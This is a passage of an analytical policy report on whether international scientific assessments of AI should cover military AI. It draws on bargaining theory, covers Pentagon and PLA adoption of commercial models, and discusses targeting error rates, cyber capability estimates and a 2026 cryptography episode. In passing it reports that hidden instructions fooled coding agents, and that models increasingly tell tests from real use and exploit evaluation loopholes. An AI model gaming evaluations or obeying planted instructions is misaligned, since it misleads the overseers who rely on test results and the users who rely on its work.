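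Military AI is more like military emissions than fallout, because outsiders depend heavily on what governments choose to report. It may be harder to assess than emissions. A researcher can estimate an air force's emissions from how much fuel it buys, but the price of a targeting system is a poor guide to how well it works. Even the scientists of 1959, who had the same seismograms to work from, produced estimates of the number of earthquakes that differed by a factor of eight.

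## What do rival states need to know about each other's military AI?

Critics of the military exclusion argue that it leaves out the capabilities rival states most need to understand about each other. Political scientists have long studied why ignorance between rivals is dangerous, mostly with armies, fleets and missiles in mind. Their work suggests what rivals could gain from a shared account of military AI, and explains why the state with the most useful information often has good reason to keep it secret.

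### The security dilemma

A state that arms to protect itself can make its neighbours less safe, even if it has no wish to attack them. The neighbours may arm in response, leaving everyone poorer and no more secure. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid a rival's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany began building a powerful navy, Britain objected that it could only be meant for attack.

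The dilemma is worse when leaders do not recognise it. They assume that a rival knows their weapons are defensive, so they treat its objections as proof of hostility. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, agreed with a senator that no country had cause to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression. Jervis also warns of the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s were so worried about provoking an insecure Germany that they misread Hitler.

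According to Jervis, the security dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack, and it almost disappears when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Forts cannot cross a border, so a country that relies on them does not threaten its neighbours much. If attacking requires different weapons that take years to build, the neighbours also get a warning.

Military AI offers little of this reassurance. Software that finds flaws in a country's own networks can also find them in a rival's, and a program that recognises tanks works on either side of a border. A new version may also be much quicker to field than a new fleet. Rivals would therefore have to judge military AI by how its owner uses it, which is harder to observe than a fort.

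Jervis thought inspection could help when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. It would calm immediate fears and give some warning of later dangers, although even perfect inspection could not guarantee that a peaceful government would stay peaceful.

### Private information and the incentive to misrepresent it

War destroys lives and property, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that they sometimes fail in part because states have private information, meaning facts about their own strength or intentions that their rivals don't know. If both sides expect to win, each may demand more than the other will give.

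Fearon attributes the failure to ignorance combined with reasons to mislead. If the two governments were only ignorant, they could tell each other what they know. But a weak state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or discourage an attack, and a strong one may hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise. Each government knows this about the other, so it discounts what it hears. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders expected some bluster from Russia and gave the warning little weight.

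The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows how secrets about military strength can have the same effect. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces, and they knew how much their own army had improved in the previous decade.

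Japan would probably have accepted a compromise, but it could not easily convince Russia that it was underestimating Japan's army. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army's quality, and a credible explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan.

A government with an unusually good targeting system could face the same difficulty today. A press release about the system would not convince a rival, and a full demonstration might show the rival how to defeat it.

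### A worked example

Suppose states A and B are in dispute over something worth 100 points that they could divide, such as territory. If they went to war, each would lose 10 points from the fighting, and the winner would take everything. Both states care only about their average result. A has a new AI system that raises its chance of winning to 0.6.

On average, A would gain 60 points from a war and lose 10 by fighting it, so it will accept no settlement that gives it less than 50. B does not know about the system and thinks A's chance of winning is only 0.3, so B values war at 70 − 10 = 60 points. B will therefore concede at most 40 points, and since A wants at least 50, no deal is possible.

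If B knew the truth, it would value war at 40 − 10 = 30 points and would concede up to 70. Any share for A between 50 and 70 would then leave both states at least as well off as fighting. The range is 20 points wide because the war would destroy 20 points in total.

| What B knows | A's chance of winning | B's estimate of that chance | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Possible shares for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
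| Nothing about the system | 0.6 | 0.3 | 50 | 40 | None |
| The system's true strength | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50 | 70 | 50 to 70 |
| Its strength and how to counter it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 40 to 60 |

In the last row, the disclosure that corrects B's estimate also helps B counter the system, so A's chance of winning falls to 0.5. Peace is still possible, but an even split of the new range gives A 50 points, the same as it would have expected from a war fought in secrecy. B gets all the benefit of avoiding the war, with 50 points instead of 30, so A has no reason to disclose anything.

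Before revealing the system, A could ask B to promise it 55 points. But once B knew how to counter the system, B could break the promise and offer 45, which A would then prefer to war. A would have to trust B or find someone to enforce the bargain.

In the example, with an even split, A gains from disclosure as long as its chance of winning stays above 0.5. More generally, A must lose less from the drop in fighting strength that disclosure causes than it would lose from the war itself. A system that still worked well after a rival had studied it would meet this condition, but one that depended on a secret trick would not.

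B does not need to know the exact truth either. If its estimate of A's chance rose from 0.3 to just above 0.4, it would concede a little over 50 points and a deal would become possible. A rough public account of what such systems can do might be enough to prevent this war, even if it did not describe A's system.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Information that would reassure a rival can also help the rival attack or counter the state that discloses it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the transparency-security trade-off and argues that it is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

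In their model, one state might arm secretly, and the other wants to be sure that it does not. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, which sets a minimum level of openness. But it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement, which sets a maximum. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspection revealed nothing of military use beyond whether the state was complying, the two states could always find a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

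Coe and Vaynman use the trade-off to explain Iraq's behaviour before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the war.

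Between the two world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count without an inspector going aboard.

Military AI is much harder to monitor than a battleship. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be severe when a capability is small, quick to produce, similar to civilian technology, or kept near other secrets. Targeting software can be all four. To judge how well it works, an inspector might need to see sensor data, communications links and examples of the targets it looks for, each of which would be valuable to an enemy. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships with cyber weapons, which are much harder to tell from civilian products.

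Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that governments want to restrain costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. This conflict is a problem for a treaty, but less so for a scientific assessment, which restricts nothing. An assessment can also work with less openness, because it does not have to detect cheating. But if it describes a real system in detail, it can expose the system's owner as much as an inspection would.

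The severity of the trade-off varies by weapon and period. An article in War on the Rocks concluded from a broad range of cases that arms control is possible whether relations are tense or good. Coe and Vaynman found that the superpowers accepted inspections during the Cold War in the rare cases where they thought the risk was mild.

### What can an international institution add?

If neither rival can believe the other, a third party may be more credible. *After Hegemony*, Keohane's 1984 study mostly about economic cooperation, compares the problem to the market for used cars. Buyers cannot tell a good car from a defective one, so they offer a low price, and owners of good cars refuse to sell. Governments that suspect the other side knows more may likewise reject an agreement that would benefit them. Keohane argues that international institutions can help by giving all their members roughly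 the same unbiased information.

He recognised that this information might not be detailed enough. A government may want to know what its partners really intend, how much they care about an issue, and whether they would keep an agreement under worse circumstances. A scientific panel could not learn these things from published research.

A panel is more useful when rivals disagree about evidence that both already have. Fearon notes that military analysts with the same facts can reach different conclusions because war is complicated. He leaves such mistakes out of his own theory, which assumes perfect reasoning, but they seem especially likely with AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that governments cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of it are imprecise and often wrong. Rival governments are therefore likely to disagree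 about how AI changes the balance of power.

States misjudge each other's military AI mainly because of secrecy and confusion about how the technology works. An assessment based on open research cannot reveal how accurate a secret system is. But it can explain, without requiring any government to disclose anything, why a high score in a laboratory may not carry over to a battlefield, or which kinds of deception still fool image-recognition software.

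A shared explanation would not guarantee agreement, as the dispute between American and Soviet seismologists in 1959 showed.

Keohane also questions whether secrecy always helps the state that practises it. Openness costs a government some bargaining advantages, but it lets others judge more easily whether the government means what it says. If a government is closed, its partners may demand more for the same agreement to allow for what they cannot see. American officials who complain that audits expose their country's mistakes should also consider how those audits help its credibility.

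### How AI could make a crisis more dangerous

In a crisis, governments have little time to correct a misjudgement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that errors can look like deliberate attacks. Automation may leave less time to check for them. Escalation could come from automated systems reacting to each other while officials work with incomplete information, without any machine deciding to start a war.

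AI may also make it harder for governments to send each other signals. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of AI models' decisions in simulated nuclear crises, reviews earlier work on this danger, including the concern that faster decisions and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling on which nuclear stability depends. If a drone crosses a border, the other side needs to know whether a commander sent it as a warning or its software made a mistake.

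The greatest danger is that AI might let one state destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this ability would weaken mutual deterrence, and that the mere impression that a rival has it might do the same. Each nuclear power would then have to take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously and keep its forces closer to immediate launch.

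In Fearon's model, an advantage from striking first is dangerous because it shrinks the range of settlements that both sides would keep. Suppose B knows A's strength, so that any share for A from 50 to 70 would avoid war. Now suppose A's chance of winning is 0.65 if it attacks first and 0.55 if B does. Each side now needs a better settlement to keep it from attacking, so the range shrinks to between 55 and 65. If the chances are 0.7 and 0.5, it shrinks to the single point of 60. Any larger advantage leaves no settlement that both sides would keep, although both would still be better off if they could trust each other not to attack.

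If governments wrongly believed that AI could already track every mobile missile or submarine, an accurate and credible report on what sensors and software can do would give them less reason to keep their forces on alert. The report could not remove a first-strike advantage that really existed.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) finds that AI may support crisis management as well as erode it. For example, better analysis could show a government that a suspicious movement was only an exercise. The evidence for both effects still comes mostly from theory, simulation and experience with older technologies, so it gives better grounds for taking misperception seriously than for estimating how often AI will cause it.

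### What would matter most?

Five subjects seem especially important for preventing rivals from misjudging each other. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of how much a full answer would help an enemy.

| Subject | What a rival would want to know | What a general scientific report could supply | Danger of full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | How often does the system succeed in real conditions? | Published results for similar methods | Moderate |
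| Reliability under attack | Can an enemy deceive or disable it? | Known types of weakness and how common they are | High |
| Human control | Who can stop the system, and how much time do they have? | Research on how people use advice from machines | Low for the rules, higher for the timing |
| Links to nuclear command | Does AI influence warnings, targeting or launch? | Ways in which such systems could fail | Low for a general policy, very high for technical details |
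| Speed of deployment | How soon could most units have a new system? | The pace of progress in civilian AI | Moderate |

Rivals are most likely to argue about how well military AI performs, but a general report could give only a broad range, because the same program may do well in a desert and badly in a forest, or fail when the enemy repaints its vehicles. A report could still correct extreme beliefs, for example that such software almost never makes mistakes or that it hardly works at all. Existing assessments may already do some of this through their tests of civilian models.

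Publishing findings about reliability under attack involves the sharpest trade-off. The UN Scientific Panel could report how often hidden instructions fooled coding agents because the finding concerned widely used civilian products. Publishing the same result for a named army's planning software would come close to giving its enemies instructions for attacking it. Rivals still share some interest in the general finding, because a government that knows how easily an enemy can mislead such software may hesitate before letting it act on its own.

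Human control is a more promising subject. If a rival's weapon fires during a crisis, a government needs to know whether a person ordered it. Militaries can describe their approval rules without revealing how the software works. Research can also show how people behave under those rules, such as whether officers question a recommendation when they have only seconds to decide. But it cannot show whether a particular military follows its own rules in wartime. A military may also prefer to keep secret how long its systems wait for approval, since an enemy who knew the wait was 30 seconds could try to strike within that time.

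Governments have so far offered mainly promises about links between AI and nuclear command. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise does not cover software that alerts those humans to an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions assurances from several countries but expresses doubt that they settle the matter for every nuclear power.

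A general report could explain the danger of false alarms without describing anyone's command system. Warning software that checks a million harmless signals a year and mistakes one in every 100,000 for an attack would be 99.999% accurate on those signals and still raise ten false alarms a year. The arithmetic is the same in Moscow, Washington and Beijing, which makes this a good subject for a shared assessment. But only the governments themselves can disclose whether they have connected such software to their nuclear forces.

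How quickly a state can deploy military AI determines how much warning its rivals get. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that a state that can arm quickly needs closer monitoring, because its cheating is more likely to succeed before anyone notices. A report on civilian AI can show how fast the underlying AI models improve, but not how long an army takes to buy a model, connect it to its equipment and train soldiers to use it. Budgets and contracts give some idea of this, but only in countries that publish them.

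A general report could therefore help a little with each subject but could not cover any of them fully. That weakens the strongest version of the critics' claim, because secrecy would keep much of the most important information out of the assessments even without the exclusion. The exclusion still prevents the assessments from correcting confusion that could be cleared up without secret information.

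### Can ambiguity keep the peace?

Some uncertainty may prevent wars. In the worked example, suppose B overestimates A's chance of winning and puts it at 0.8. B would then concede up to 90 points, instead of the 70 it would concede if it knew the truth, so A has good reason not to correct the mistake. A weak state might be safer if its enemies overestimate its drones or hackers.

Uncertainty about who is responsible can also calm a conflict. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that great powers can sometimes avoid escalation by fighting through proxies whose actions they can deny. A government that cannot prove who attacked its networks has an excuse not to retaliate.

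Experiments reviewed in *AI Arms and Influence* suggest that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because a leader has less chance to back down. A state might therefore want its rival to fear that a machine would retaliate.

These arguments are weak because a state cannot choose which mistake its rival makes. The secrecy that leads one rival to put A's chance at 0.8 may lead another to put it at 0.3, and the lower estimate ends in war. A frightened rival may also build more weapons or prepare to strike first instead of making concessions. Iraq's secrecy did not protect it in 2003. Automated retaliation deters only an enemy that knows about it, so a state that relied on it would need to disclose at least its existence.

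A general assessment would still leave plenty of ambiguity. It could report that a type of weapon often fails in bad weather without revealing to a rival whether a particular army had solved the problem.

### Can information speed up a race?

A state that learns a rival is close behind may hurry. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states competing to field a powerful but dangerous military technology. Each state can improve its position by putting less effort into safety, but a disaster would harm them all. If states learn that they are far apart, they compete less, because the leader can be careful with little risk of being overtaken and the state behind is unlikely to catch up. If they learn that they are nearly level, they have more reason to put less effort into safety. The race is usually more dangerous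 when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory.

An older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman has a gloomier result, that the risk of disaster rises as competitors know more about their own and each other's capabilities. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that the model compares competitors who know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. In the model, uncertainty makes competitors more cautious because they cannot tell whether a little extra risk would win the race.

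Real governments may not react to uncertainty so calmly. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and they demanded more American ones. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a few. The false belief had helped drive the arms race, but learning the truth did not stop it, and the United States continued a large missile programme.

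Accurate information can make war more likely. If A's chance of winning is 0.3 this year but will be 0.8 from next year onwards, B may prefer to fight now, because A cannot make a binding promise to stay moderate once it is stronger. Fearon points out that this kind of war can occur even when both sides fully agree about their relative strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such commitment problems are a greater danger than private information in the period before one state develops superintelligent AI. If so, a scientific report that convinced B of A's coming advantage could increase the risk of war.

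The effect depends on what the report contains. A ranking of national capabilities would show governments who was close behind and who was about to pull ahead, the facts most likely to speed up a race or tempt a state to attack early. Evidence about how military AI fails is more likely to slow a race, because a government gains less from being first with a system it cannot trust. An AI assessment could study common dangers without ranking the two sides, as the nuclear bodies of the Cold War did.

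## How much do civilian assessments reveal about military AI?

Defenders of the military exclusion can argue that it leaves out little, because armed forces now use many of the general-purpose models that the assessments already study. If a chatbot sometimes invents facts when a company uses it to plan deliveries, it will probably also invent them when an army uses it to plan supply convoys. This argument is convincing for office tasks but less so for weapons, which depend on much besides the model.

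### Commercial models in the US military

In December 2025, a few months after signing contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal that lets soldiers and civilian staff use commercial models for unclassified work. More than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months and set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the portal only on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Both companies had signed their contracts more than a year earlier, so the date of a contract is a poor guide to when soldiers get a model.

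In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks. Some of these networks hold top-secret material. It was unclear whether all eight already had permission to operate there.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that the models could speed up a lot of paperwork, such as filling out forms and formatting talking points. She said the agreements would give staff the same capabilities civilians use every day. That is close to the defenders' argument, but Kahn also said staff needed training against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Testing the model cannot show whether staff get that training.

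### The dispute over terms of use

Anthropic was the first of these companies to get its models onto the Pentagon's classified networks. Its contract terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion on the blog Bot Mutiny, says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts, and that Anthropic refused the wording in February. In March Hegseth declared Anthropic's Claude models a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered their removal within 180 days.

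Hegseth had issued two designations under separate laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Morse predicted in November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), that the full appeals court would probably rehear that case.

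OpenAI took over much of the classified work under a separate agreement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three red lines, one of which rules out mass domestic surveillance. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* reports that one Pentagon contractor said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations.

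A foreign government could learn more about American policy from this dispute than from either assessment. The dispute shows that the Pentagon wants to be free to use commercial models for any lawful purpose and that some suppliers have set limits, but it doesn't show whether any commander has let a language model choose a target.

The dispute also involved two claims that scientists could examine. Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The appeals court's majority worried that heavily restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Civilian research on reliability, and on how often models refuse reasonable requests, is relevant to both claims. But the UN Scientific Panel is not allowed to apply that research to weapons, and the Safety Report has not done so.

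### Open-weight models in the Chinese military

A Chinese company would be very unlikely to sue the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in open court, so outsiders have to learn about the PLA's use of AI from other sources. The best-known example is ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool that Chinese researchers, some of whom worked at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described in 2024. They built it from Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but it had no practical way to enforce them once anyone could download the model.

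*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatBIT as demonstrated rather than deployed. It also lists Defense Llama, which the American company Scale AI built from a later version of Llama for national-security users. Rival countries had adapted models from the same family, so public tests of Llama gave some information about both. This is a strong example for those who defend leaving military AI out of the assessments.

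Chinese developers have since released strong open-weight models. In October 2025 a separate Reuters investigation found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied more than 2,800 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many of the contract winners were civilian companies and universities, not the large state-owned arms makers.

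Procurement records show what an army wants to buy and sometimes who won the contract, but they rarely show whether the supplier delivered a working product or whether soldiers use it. Armies also tend to leave their most sensitive purchases out of public notices. A tender that mentions DeepSeek might lead to a targeting program or to a better search engine for a staff college.

There is also much more public information about American military AI than about Chinese military AI. The list of 26 military systems by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, which uses public data from 2019 to 2024, includes 12 American systems and three Chinese ones. They mark four of the American systems as deployed and none of the Chinese ones. China may have fielded less or published less, and we can't tell which from the list. Chinese readers can learn about the other side's systems more easily. For example, the Chinese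 military's news site, 中国军网, has published an article on how the American armed forces use the Maven Smart System, *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*.

### What carries over from civilian tests?

A model is likely to have the same general weaknesses in military use as in civilian use. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems still had trouble counting objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic mistakes in long tasks. Trouble with counting would matter to an officer who asks a model how many trucks appear in a photograph. Models have improved since then, but an army using an older model would still face that model's weaknesses.

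Public tests are a less reliable guide when an army modifies the model. Bengio and colleagues note that developers increasingly improve models after initial training, by refining them for specific tasks or letting them use more computing power to produce an answer. An army can do both by tuning a model on its own maps, intelligence reports and radio traffic, then running it on far more hardware than an outside tester can afford. Its version might do much better than the public one on military questions, but it might also have new faults that only people with access to it could find.

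Military AI is already diverging to some extent from the civilian models that the assessments cover. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon was moving its classified work off Anthropic's models and deploying "military-tuned" frontier models. Stone's *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026) reported that American generals had also begun calling small defence AI companies after the break with Anthropic. The assessments concentrate on the large general-purpose developers, so they would be less likely to cover these small companies' products.

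### What do model tests leave out?

Much of the military value of AI comes from connecting it to other systems. Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the American military used to analyse data. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). An officer who once had to compare several screens may now see the same information on one, which could save more time than a better model would. Testing the model would not reveal that saving, nor would it show whether Maven receives satellite images quickly enough or what a unit would do if Maven failed.

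Enemies also try to make military software fail. If they jam a drone's radio link, the drone cannot use a large model in a data centre and has to rely on a smaller model on board. A high score for the large model is then only weak evidence that the drone will perform well.

Simple tricks can fool AI systems. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test in which American engineers trained a robot for several days to detect approaching Marines. They then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted across the field, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. All eight succeeded. The system had learned to recognise people walking, and its training data contained few examples of people approaching under a box.

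Unfamiliar surroundings can cause similar failures even without enemy interference. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this brittleness, a rapid fall in performance when a system meets conditions unlike its training data. In one of their examples, an army trains a system on many landscapes but tests and adjusts it only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment could improve the system's performance in Europe while worsening it in the tropics, and nobody would notice until a unit used it there.

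Armies can't fully test for this in peacetime. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that governments might even seek out a conflict to learn how their systems perform. That seems a weak motive for starting a war, but a government already at war has good reason to try out new equipment, and could learn far more about its own systems than a rival that had tested only on ranges.

Doctrine, the rules and habits that guide how a force fights, also affects results. Two armies could use the same targeting program and have very different error rates if one required an officer to check each target against a second source while the other allowed a single glance at the screen.

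### Estimating a rival's cyber operations

Suppose an official in Beijing wants to know what American cyber units can do with AI and has only the two public assessments. The UN Panel found that the best models of early 2026 could reproduce most of the known vulnerabilities in one large test, and that one model could turn published flaws in Linux into working attacks. American companies built many of the leading models and sell to the Pentagon, so the official should start by assuming that American units can get tools at least this good.

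It is much harder to say how much better their tools might be. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). The official could not tell from this announcement whether the testers included any cyber unit.

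*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes, also examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. Some government experts have therefore seen abilities that no public assessment covers.

Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so even a developer's tests of its own model could miss dangerous abilities. Public results give the official a minimum estimate of what American units could do, but no maximum.

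The official would next have to work out what a capable model adds to an actual operation. Suppose an intrusion has four steps and an AI agent succeeds at each 80% of the time. It would complete all four only 41% of the time. If it tried ten similar networks and the attempts were independent, it would almost certainly get into at least one. But a failed attempt might alert the defenders of the other nine. An agent with the same test score could therefore be a serious threat to a whole industry or a rather poor tool against one well-guarded ministry, depending on what the attacker wants and how much risk of detection it will accept.

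The official could not learn from any public test which Chinese networks the United States had already entered, how many undisclosed flaws it had saved for later, or what its leaders would authorise in a crisis. Reports of past attacks help a little. American AI companies have published much of the evidence on how state-associated groups use their models, but they have little reason to expose their own government's operations. The public record therefore probably reveals more about China than about the United States.

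### Estimating a rival's battlefield targeting

An American official trying to estimate how well Chinese software finds targets would learn less from the civilian assessments, because the Safety Report leaves out narrow AI and the UN Panel discusses it mainly in civilian fields. The official could infer from the open literature that China has access to good image-recognition methods, since Chinese researchers publish many of them.

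The estimate becomes unreliable at the next step, from a laboratory score to battlefield performance. In the invented example below, a program finds 95% of missile launchers in tests and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers. Its owner uses it to search an area that contains 20 launchers.

| Conditions | Launchers found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 other vehicles | 19 | 20 | 49% |
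| 20,000 other vehicles | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| 2,000 other vehicles and 40 decoys, which fool the program 80% of the time | 19 | 52 | 27% |
| 2,000 other vehicles in unfamiliar terrain, where it finds 70% of launchers and mistakes 3% of other vehicles | 14 | 60 | 19% |

The program is the same in every row. With light traffic, about half of its alarms are correct. When traffic is ten times heavier, an army that fired at every alarm would waste ten missiles for each launcher it hit. An official who knew only the test scores could not tell which row would apply, because that depends on where China used the program and what the other side had done to fool it.

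A second sensor might help. If radar could rule out 90% of the false alarms without rejecting any real launchers, the 200 false alarms in heavy traffic would fall to 20, and about half of all alarms would again be correct. The official would need to know whether Chinese units had such a radar, whether it shared data with the program in time, and whether it kept working under jamming. Civilian assessments don't address these questions, and satellite photographs of the equipment would show only whether the units had the radar.

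The official would still not know how an alarm leads to an attack. A program that sends suggestions to an analyst is less dangerous than one that passes coordinates straight to a missile battery, especially in a crisis. Chinese tenders might show that the PLA wanted faster targeting, but not how much checking its officers do under pressure.

Civilian assessments are more useful for estimating military cyber capabilities than targeting capabilities. Civilian and military cyber tasks overlap heavily because both can involve finding the same flaws in software such as web browsers. Targeting overlaps less with civilian work because a targeting system has to use particular sensors to find particular objects that an adversary is trying to hide. In both cases, readers would learn much more about the technology than about a rival.

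### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The assessments depend on published research, so they reveal less when companies or governments withhold results. This can happen quickly in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher.

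Outsiders could check such results. A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explains that the HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could check whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was harder to verify. A computer-checked proof can help with a result like this, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem matches the intended claim.

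Five months later the companies handled new findings very differently. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national-security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The next day The New York Times reported that some weeks earlier the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to be left to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA, according to the summary in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026).

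Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December after their researchers separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public, and they did not mention a pause. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

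There are conflicting accounts of the NSA's role. VandeHei reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause, that it was unclear whether all of them had, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reports that on 8 December the NSA said it was not slowing AI and disputed the reports of a request to pause.

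The restriction on findings matters for an assessment whether or not the NSA asked for a pause. The UN Panel could reasonably treat the episode as civilian, since the same cryptography protects banks and private messages, but it could report little beyond the companies' own account and a British official's confirmation. Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid. The NSA had briefed the centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Independent scientists could not check Whitehouse's judgement, and they did not know how much computing power an attack would need or how quickly AI was making such attacks easier.

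There are good reasons to withhold a method of attack until people have replaced the systems it threatens. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and other organisations may take much longer. The companies might publish the method afterwards, though they have not promised to. The UN Panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, so it may well have to leave out the details of the method.

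Secrecy about cryptography has misled outside experts before. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing the Data Encryption Standard found a powerful way to attack ciphers and strengthened the design against it. They kept the method secret at the NSA's request. Outsiders saw unexplained changes to the design and suspected that the agency had added a hidden weakness. The suspicion eased only around 1990, when the academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method and found that the standard resisted it unusually well. Even a careful review of the open literature in 1980 would have missed the attack.

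A rival that reads about the December findings has the same difficulty. Chinese officials could conclude that the United States can already read some of their encrypted traffic, or that the companies have found a theoretical weakness with no practical use yet. VandeHei reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, which is somewhere between those two conclusions. An assessment could not narrow the range using the published science.

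The NSA's scrutiny may affect which models become public, as well as which findings do. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and he compared the process to a secret regulatory regime. If agencies and companies withhold the strongest models and the most dangerous results, readers of the assessments could mistake missing publications for slower progress.

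## Do other bodies assess military AI?

Bengio's team left autonomous weapons out of the 2024 interim Safety Report on the grounds that other international forums already dealt with them. Many forums discuss military AI, including several that have started since then, but none regularly reviews the research and tells governments how much confidence it deserves.

### The expert group on autonomous weapons

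The longest-running forum is the Geneva expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty from the early 1980s whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and other governments and outside organisations may attend the group's meetings. The "experts" are government delegations, many of whose members are diplomats and lawyers.

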